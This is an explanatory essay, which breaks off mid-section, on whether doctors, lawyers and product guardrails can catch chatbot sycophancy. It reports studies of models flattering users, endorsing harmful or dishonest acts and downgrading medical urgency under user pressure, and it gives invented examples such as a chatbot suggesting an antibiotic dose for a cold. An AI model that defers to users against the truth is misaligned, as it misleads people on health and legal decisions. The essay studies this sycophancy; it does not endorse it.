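# Can Professional Oversight and Product Guardrails Contain Chatbot Sycophancy?

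## What is chatbot sycophancy, and why might experts and safeguards contain it?

Chatbot sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with its users, flatter them or defer to them regardless of what is correct. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text how to generate it. Developers then train these models further to give answers people approve of, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. This is an obvious concern when someone asks about a rash or a lawsuit. A common reply is that doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and product safeguards catch bad advice wherever it could do serious harm.

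Suppose a man with a cold asks a chatbot whether the amoxicillin left over from last winter will help. It correctly answers that viruses cause colds and antibiotics do nothing against them. He replies that the pills cleared up his last cold in two days. The chatbot apologises, says he knows his own body best and suggests a dose. Or suppose a tenant with broken heating says she will stop paying rent and asks for a letter to her landlord. The chatbot praises her for standing up for herself and writes a good letter, but doesn't mention that in many places a tenant who withholds rent without following a set procedure risks eviction.

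Both exchanges are made up, but the pattern is real. The second contains no false statement at all, only a missing warning.

Users are often right, so a chatbot can agree with them without being sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only "inappropriate agreement" as sycophancy, meaning that the model endorses what users believe, want or think of themselves when it should have corrected them, added a caveat or held its ground. SycEval, a Stanford test, challenged three chatbots on mathematics and medical questions. According to United Nations University's *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models*, the chatbots moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of responses and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%, and only the second kind of change is sycophancy under this definition.

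Sycophancy also differs from fabrication and ignorance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes fabrication, or hallucination, as presenting inaccurate or misleading information as fact. The standard example is an invented court case, which can appear whether or not the user has expressed a view. A model that doesn't know the answer gets the question wrong however it is phrased. To isolate sycophancy, researchers ask a question neutrally, then ask it again with the user's mistaken belief attached.

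In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested assistants with 15 famous poems. They first confirmed that each assistant could name the right poet, then asked it to analyze the poem under the wrong poet's name. The assistants frequently accepted the wrong name. In another test, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then switched to India when the user doubted the answer and asked if it was sure. These models are long out of date, but the method still distinguishes sycophancy from ignorance because it shows that the assistant could give the right answer before the user's opinion displaced it.

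Sycophancy is harder to catch than an invented case, which anyone can expose by looking it up. A sycophantic answer usually matches what the user already thought, so the user has the least reason to check it.

### How training comes to reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask them to pick the better one. They use these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. Then they adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Whether an answer is true affects this process only through the raters' judgement. If raters tend to prefer answers that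 side with the user, the reward model scores such answers higher, and the final step pushes the chatbot towards them.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when that push increases sycophancy. In the idealised case, the trained model gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to π₀(*y*) · e^(β·r(*y*)), where π₀ is the model's original probability for that answer, r is the reward score and β is how strongly the developers optimise for reward. If a prompt contains a user's mistake and agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones, even light optimisation makes agreement more common. The size of the shift also depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the original chance of agreeing, so the effect is large when the original model agrees about half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees.

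To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues planted mistaken beliefs in factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, while the correcting answers scored higher on most. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Because the study tested reward models on planted errors, the 30–40% figure does not show how often chatbots flatter users in practice.

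How strongly raters prefer agreeable answers is less settled than it looked in 2023. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though raters also tended to favour truthful answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where agreeing was appropriate. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators slightly favoured the less validating one.

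Models learn to flatter partly because people like flattery, and the strength of this effect depends on who rates the responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a source of sycophancy that is unrelated to raters, so better raters would not remove it. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

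### What sycophantic advice does to people

The best-known evidence on users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on requests for personal advice. Their measure, the action endorsement rate, is the share of replies that affirm what the user did or plans to do, out of all replies that explicitly take a position on it. Another language model classified the replies, and the team checked its labels against human ones.

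On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is in the wrong, using only posts where the vote had gone against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them (the human figure is 0% only because of how the team chose the posts). In one case, reproduced by the technology site The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been wrong to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that there were no bins. A third set of prompts described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of those.

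The human advice in this comparison came from top-voted Reddit replies and newspaper-style advice columnists, according to the preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). These advisers were not professionals in any licensed field, so the 49% figure compares chatbots with ordinary good advice, not with advice from a doctor or a solicitor.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effect. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it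 but did not weaken its influence on their judgement.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back, and many described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". The participants were all in the US and mostly reported intentions. The study also had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the gap may reflect the critical replies' negative effect on people. Still, these reactions make users poorly placed to catch the error, so someone else would have to.

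### The optimistic reply

An optimist can accept all of this and point out that the harm in the live experiment was an unmended quarrel. The optimist would add that where a mistake can kill or bankrupt someone, society long ago stopped relying on a single adviser's honesty. Surgery, most prescription drugs and advocacy in court pass through people who hold a licence, owe their clients a duty of care and can lose their livelihood for carelessness. Hard cases get a second opinion. Courts award damages and insurers price the risk, so hospitals and law firms have a financial reason to catch errors, whatever the source. Products add guardrails, meaning safeguards such as refusals, filters, warnings, restricted menus of options and referrals to a person. On this view, the whole system can be safe even if the chatbot is unreliable, just as an aircraft can be safe even though its parts sometimes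 fail, and flattery does its damage mainly in low-stakes uses such as poems and arguments with flatmates.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend several parts of this optimistic argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see "extremely strong safety-related speed limits in highly consequential tasks", which regulators often enforce, and they expect AI to keep spreading slowly there. They think market forces will provide much of the remaining protection, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. They also count existing controls, from financial controls to safety rules, as "multiple layers of protection against catastrophic misalignment". That phrase refers to AI systems acting against people's intentions on a disastrous scale. It is natural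 for an optimist to extend it to a chatbot that humours a patient, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not do so themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor also do not believe that a human reviewer makes AI safe. They see a very limited role for a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. They argue that in most settings, reviewing every decision loses so much of the benefit of automation that either the reviewer starts approving outputs without scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, fail-safes and tight limits on what a system can access. They also say the market did not make social media safe. People can trace a car crash to the car, but harm from a social media feed is hard to attribute, so companies had less to fear. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble feeds. Advice that a person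 reads at home and acts on alone looks more like the feed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) finds the same faith in human reviewers in the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, in consultants' recommendations, and in the notices that tell chatbot users to check important information. The paper criticises current practice and insists that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". Bengio and colleagues make an optimistic case based on an engineering approach called defence-in-depth, which uses several independent layers of protection, each of them flawed, so that when one fails another still holds. They compare this to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together achieve what none of them can alone.

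How we judge RLHF also depends on whether professionals and guardrails can contain sycophancy. Developers could fix harmless, obvious failures between versions, much as OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 after users complained that it fawned. Ordinary sycophancy draws fewer complaints. The people it misleads rate it higher, and developers can use those ratings in the next round of training. Because the ratings reward the failure they should expose, someone outside the conversation has to notice it. Unless professionals and guardrails reliably do so, sycophancy is more than a nuisance, since it can affect medical and legal decisions without anyone recording an error.

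For the backstop to work in a given case, four things have to be true:

1. A check takes place. A professional or a working guardrail meets the advice before the user acts on it. Nobody checks the man with the leftover amoxicillin, because he already has the pills.
2. The checker notices the error. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Trials have found it among professionals too.
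3. The check is independent of the error, meaning that the checker's chance of missing it does not rise because an earlier step made it. A lawyer who reviews a memo that a chatbot wrote to fit that lawyer's own theory is not an independent check on the theory.
4. The checker has the time and authority to change the outcome. Without them, review turns into rubber-stamping: approval that could not have gone any other way.

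The success rates at each step multiply, so the whole process is less reliable than any single step. If nine in ten risky answers reach a checker, checkers notice eight in ten of the errors they see, and they can act on nine in ten of those, about 35% of the errors still get through. Independence matters most when there is more than one reviewer. Two people who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred, provided their misses are unrelated. If the second tends to overlook whatever the first overlooked, the pair will miss nearly one in ten.

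## How much chatbot advice does a professional ever see?

The closest evidence on how often professionals see chatbot advice comes from surveys, the fullest of which are American surveys about health. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, asked people who had consulted a chatbot whether they later saw a professional. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a Gallup survey on AI use before, after and instead of a healthcare visit. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* covers why people use chatbots for health information.

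| Survey | Dates | US adults | Question, in outline | Share who use AI for health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 24 February to 2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Use for physical or mental health information or advice in the past year | 32% |
| Gallup (Raynes and Maese) | 27 October to 22 December 2025 | Over 5,500 | Any use so far for health information or advice | 25% |
| Pew Research Center | 22 to 28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Whether they ever use chatbots for any of eight listed health reasons | 34% |

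Question wording probably explains part of the spread. Gallup's 25% is about 66 million people, according to its research partner West Health (2026). But Raynes and Maese also say that 14% of recent users, or 14 million adults, skipped a visit because of AI advice, which implies about 100 million recent users. This total is probably higher because Gallup also listed health topics one by one. In the West Health-Gallup results, 24% of all adults had asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese report 59% of recent users for the same topic, which implies that around 40% of adults were recent users. Someone who asks a chatbot about vitamins may not think of it as health advice until an interviewer mentions nutrition.

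KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health, 42% followed up with a professional. The figures are rough because the groups were small (407 and 234 people, with margins of error of 6 and 8 percentage points). They suggest that about 12% of US adults asked AI about their physical health in the past year and did not follow up with a doctor. Among adults under 30, KFF put that share at 21%.

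Users can also follow up with a professional without having the chatbot's advice checked. A woman might ask about a rash, buy the cream the chatbot suggests, and mention the rash at a routine appointment two months later. She followed up, but only after acting on the advice, and her doctor may never hear about the chatbot. So the 58% is best read as an upper limit on how many of these users had a professional check the advice in time. But many questions don't need a doctor, and some users have already seen one. Pew found that 22% of adults use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results.

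Even the upper limit is well below what the optimistic argument needs. Suppose 58% of risky answers reached a professional, who noticed eight in ten of the errors and could act on nine in ten of those. About 58% of the errors would still go uncorrected, or 70% at the follow-up rate for mental health questions. People may follow up more often when a question is serious, which would lower these figures, but KFF's results do not separate serious questions from trivial ones.

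The hardest cases are those where someone asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor at all, because the advice affects whether any check takes place. KFF found that 16% of adults had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor about their physical health, and Pew found 15%. If a chatbot goes along with a man's hope that his chest pain is indigestion, he may never see the doctor who could have corrected it. The 14% in Gallup's survey who skipped a visit attributed the decision to AI information or advice. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, but the survey doesn't show how many.

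Some evidence suggests that reassurance from others can push chatbots towards less urgent advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) summarises a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026. When family or friends in a test case played down the symptoms, the chatbot's advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds of a shift were nearly 12 times as high (odds ratio 11.7), though the confidence interval was wide, from 3.7 to 36.6. According to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026), OpenAI says that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day, so even a rare error of this kind would affect many people.

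### Legal and financial questions

The best legal figures are British. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for "help, information, or advice" about it. Many of the disputes concerned housing, employment, debt, consumer problems or family law. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) notes that these largely fall outside legal aid, the public funding that pays for lawyers. The tenant with the broken heating is a typical case and may well have no solicitor to show her letter to.

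The published findings don't include the share of users who had a lawyer review the chatbot's answer. Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026) does report that people commonly used chatbots to check what their lawyers had told them. That could expose a careless lawyer, but it could also lead a client to reject good advice. A client who dislikes a solicitor's warning can describe the case to a chatbot in a more flattering way and get a more welcome answer.

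There is even less evidence on financial questions. The JUSTICE survey includes debt disputes, but there seems to be no equivalent of the health polls for investments, pensions or tax. Any claim that financial advisers see more or less of this advice than doctors do would be a guess.

### What the companies' policies require

Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules that seem, at first, to put a professional into conversations like these.

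Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, sets requirements for AI recommendations it classifies as high-risk. Medical examples include diagnosing a condition, interpreting a person's symptoms to advise on treatment, and recommending or adjusting a drug or its dose. Legal examples include telling someone what to do in a specific matter and preparing documents for them to sign or file. Financial examples include personal recommendations to buy or sell particular investments and advice on someone's own taxes. The policy also covers institutional decisions on matters such as credit, insurance, housing, jobs and public benefits.

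A qualified person with the authority to change any such recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it goes out as advice to "an individual who might rely on it" or anyone uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. The recipient must also be told that AI helped produce the advice.

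The exclusions are broad. Nobody has to review general information that the model does not apply to a person's circumstances, wellness content on topics such as sleep and exercise, explanations of advice that a qualified person has already given, or internal drafts and research that are not the final recommendation. Institutions can also skip the review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim. Under these definitions, the rule does not cover "What does amoxicillin treat?" but appears to cover "Should I take the amoxicillin in my cupboard?" It probably also covers the tenant's letter, if that counts as a legal document for her to sign.

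It is unclear whether the rule applies when the person asking is also the patient or the tenant. It may, because the policy binds individuals who use the Claude app as well as businesses, its high-risk requirements cover "anyone" who uses the products to make such a recommendation, and no exclusion mentions a person's own case. But the requirements seem to be written for two parties, one giving advice and the other relying on it, and it would be pointless to tell someone typing into Claude that AI was involved. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* said that the requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. That fits a company serving its customers but doesn't settle whether the rule covers people asking for themselves.

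Applying the rule to a person's own case would also be odd, because the man with the cold would break it by reading his answer before a doctor had approved it. The narrower interpretation is more plausible, but the difference hardly matters for him because the policy makes the user responsible for review and Anthropic does not promise to supply a reviewer.

OpenAI has changed its wording. The 2025 version barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. That could cover users seeking advice for themselves. OpenAI said at the time that it had not changed how its models behave, so the wording did not lead to professionals being involved in users' chats.

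OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, instead prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to "others" without appropriate professional involvement. A person asking ChatGPT about her own rash is not building or offering a tool or advising anyone else, so the clause does not seem to apply to her. The policies also govern how customers use OpenAI's services, so the clause does not commit OpenAI to having a clinician review ChatGPT's own answers.

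A separate clause forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas including medicine, law and finance. Someone who reads an answer and decides what to do has not automated anything in the ordinary sense. The clause is harder to apply to an AI agent that files a person's tax return or court form. It does not specify who the reviewer must be or what they must know, so the user's own approval might be enough.

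Under the two policies, a company that builds a symptom checker or a tenants' advice service on either firm's models has to involve a professional in the kinds of advice the policies cover. But neither policy provides a reviewer for people who open ChatGPT or Claude and ask about themselves.

### How well do users check for themselves?

Without a professional, the user has to check the advice, and many users believe they can. In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 US adults, KFF (2026) found that 69% of those who used AI for health information at least monthly were confident they could tell whether that information was true. Fewer may try to check it. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) found that only 12 of 63 chatbot users cross-checked the health information they got, while 30 followed the advice. That sample is very small and drawn from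 an online panel, and the data are at least a year and a half old.

A randomised experiment gives a better idea of how well people do when they try. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) used ten medical scenarios written by three doctors, including one in which a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right response to each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. The team then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of the last group was a search engine or a trusted website.

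When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, their answers included at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right level of care about as often as the group without an assigned chatbot, but that group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

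Part of the problem was that people gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the first message included only some of the necessary details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model, but users often left it out of their final answers.

The study also gives a rough measure of how well users sorted good suggestions from bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions on users' final lists, 38.7% were correct. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users' judgement added less than five percentage points.

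Bean and colleagues describe a few users who did better. Some steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one seems to have deliberately held back some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. Others relied on the model's tone, including one who explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with human users and current models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on judging how urgently patients need care. It traced much of the failure in an earlier test to the exam-style format, so the models may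 be better at triage than that test suggested. But it had no human users, and Bean and colleagues found that a model's score when tested alone was a poor guide to how well people did with it. The newer result therefore can't replace a repeat of the experiment.

The participants were also acting out someone else's illness, so they had no reason to want a particular diagnosis. A real patient may badly want a lump to be a harmless cyst. The experiment therefore tested ordinary checking, with little of the pressure that brings out sycophancy.

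*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) added that pressure, although with simulated patients. GPT-4o-Mini played the patient in 1,273 multiple-choice cases based on the US medical licensing exam. In the standard version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers from the start, emphasised whatever supported it and played down the rest without leaving it out. After three rounds of conversation, the model acting as doctor had to choose a final answer.

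All six main models were less accurate with the biased patient, by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% correct to 73.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8% to 65.8%. ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With three wrong options in each case, about a third of the errors should match the patient's belief by chance. The actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, so the models' answers were shifting towards the patient's belief, not just becoming more random.

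These falls probably overstate the everyday problem. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated an unusually firm and persistent belief, and that their simulated patients used textbook terms that real patients might not. The models are also well out of date, and one result suggests that models that reason at length before answering may resist much better. When o1-mini, an early model of this kind, handled the whole conversation, its score fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%.

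The researchers also tested a second opinion by having each of the six models talk to the patient and then giving the transcript to o1-mini for the final answer. With biased patients, this raised ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 25.0% to 63.7% but slightly lowered GPT-4o's, to 72.8%. No pairing scored above 75.5%, well below the 85.1% o1-mini scored when it questioned the patient itself. Zuo and colleagues think the biased framing may persist in the transcript and limit what the second model can do with it.

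The same might happen when a patient takes a chatbot's conclusion to a doctor. Doctors who start again with their own questions are in a better position. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an old outpatient study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. Someone who checks a chatbot's conclusion alone doesn't have a doctor's questions or a second model to help, and may have introduced the mistaken belief themselves.

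### What if the alternative is no advice at all?

Defenders of chatbots can reply that most people still see professionals. In KFF's February poll, 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from a professional in the past year, and PBS concluded from the findings that AI tools have not stopped people from seeking care. In Gallup's survey, 59% of recent users said they used AI to research on their own before seeing a doctor, and 56% said they did so after a visit. Of those who had used AI for health information, 46% said it made them more confident when talking to a provider. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the British legal survey, where chatbot users were more likely to seek help from Citizens Advice or another advice charity as well.

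The 80% figure is a fair reply to anyone who thinks chatbots have replaced doctors, but it is less reassuring about errors. It is a share of people, and professional oversight has to work for each piece of advice. Someone can see a doctor in March and act on a chatbot's advice about something else in June.

Some people ask chatbots about their health because they can't afford a doctor or get an appointment, and it would be unfair to judge a chatbot against a doctor they were never going to see. In KFF's poll, 19% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% (38% of those under 30) said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Gallup found that 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

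A search engine or a good public website is a fairer comparison. In the Oxford-led experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who used those did at least as well as chatbot users, though current models might reverse that result. Lack of access also explains only part of chatbot use. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults.

For people who cannot see a professional, a chatbot may well be better than nothing, but they also have nobody to catch its mistakes. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults.

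## How many wrong answers do professionals catch when they check?

Doctors miss many errors when they check advice from software. In the recent experiments that allow an estimate, doctors given wrong advice still reached the right answer about 20% to 65% of the time, depending on the task, their experience and how convincing the advice looked. If nine in ten risky answers reach a doctor, who catches 65% of the errors and can act on nine in ten of those, 47% of the errors still get through. Most of the controlled research is on aviation and medicine, so it is a weaker guide to how lawyers and financial advisers perform.

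### Following bad advice and missing what the tool missed

Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into commission and omission errors. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug because the software recommended it makes a commission error. A doctor who relies on the software to warn about drug interactions, and so misses one it doesn't flag, makes an omission error. *Michael is better than Mehmet* cites a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who traced both errors to using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking".

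Sycophantic advice can cause either kind of error. A solicitor who approved the letter for the tenant with the broken heating, without noticing that it lacked a warning about eviction, would make an omission error.

In a classic aviation experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it outperformed those who had it. Skitka reports in *Automation* that the computer modestly improved performance on events where it made no error. Both groups faced the same events, so having the computer, rather than general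 carelessness, caused the extra omissions among the students who used it.

Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing instrument readings that they expected but that had not appeared, so a professional can sincerely report a check that never happened. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed problems and followed wrong directions as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong directions, but not how often they missed problems.

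Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. They explained automation bias by how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People have limited attention, so it makes sense to give less of it to whatever a reliable tool already monitors. This habit usually works, which may be why it is hard to train people out of it.

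Medicine had this problem long before chatbots. In a systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted that most research showed clinicians performing better overall with decision-support software, but that the research often overlooked new errors the software introduced. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. It also describes a study in which faulty alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

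### Physicians with ChatGPT and planted errors

The most direct test of doctors checking a chatbot is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half had access to recommendations without planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the planted errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted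 ChatGPT.

The trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify* (2025), sets out the scoring. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers marked each part without knowing which group the physician was in, so a physician who chose the wrong diagnosis could still earn points for proposing a sensible test.

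Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The training did not fully protect them from bad advice, but in a later trial of 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about the advice's likely accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

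These averages understate the loss on the flawed cases, because they include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm on those three, an average loss of 14 points across all six cases means an average loss of about 28 points on the three flawed ones.

The trial's abstract does not report results separately for flawed and sound cases, so the 28 points are an inference. The figure would be too high if physicians who spotted an error stopped trusting ChatGPT and ignored its good advice on other cases, and too low if spotting an error made them more careful throughout. The inference has some support because scores varied much more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), as they would if physicians did well on some cases and badly on others.

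The same reasoning gives a rough catch rate. The group with planted errors chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases overall. If it did so in 90.5% of the cases with sound advice, it must have done so in about 62% of those with flawed advice. That may overstate how often physicians caught errors, because some of them never looked at ChatGPT's advice and had no error to catch.

### Is wrong advice worse than no advice?

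Qazi and colleagues had no group working without AI, so the 28-point gap between good and bad advice combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help.

In an earlier trial in Pakistan, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with similar training worked either with an LLM or with conventional resources alone. Those with the LLM scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points. Together, the two trials suggest that good advice adds about 28 points and bad advice erases that gain, so a misled doctor scores about the same as a doctor without AI. This comparison is crude because the physicians differed and the cases may have too, but it shows that doctors given bad advice can score far below those given good advice without scoring below those given none.

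The help is not always so large. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with an LLM and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. If good advice adds only two points, bad advice that lowers scores by anything like 28 would leave a doctor much worse off than no advice.

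In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were less accurate with wrong advice from an AI imaging tool than with no advice. The clinicians were given written cases, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 points, while those from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7%. The researchers hoped that showing clinicians how the model had reached its prediction would expose the bias. With these visual explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that "clinicians may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI".

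*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger drop in accuracy among 27 radiologists reading mammograms, although it compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with readings made without AI. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each scan. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still misjudged more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion.

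Some of what looks like excessive trust in machines may be ordinary deference to plausible advice. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whichever label it carried. An LLM's fluency could make this worse, but *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested that directly.

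### Real errors instead of planted ones

A planted error may be easier to spot than a real one if the researchers make it crude, or harder if they design it to deceive. Real errors also tend to occur on difficult cases, where the doctor is more likely to be wrong.

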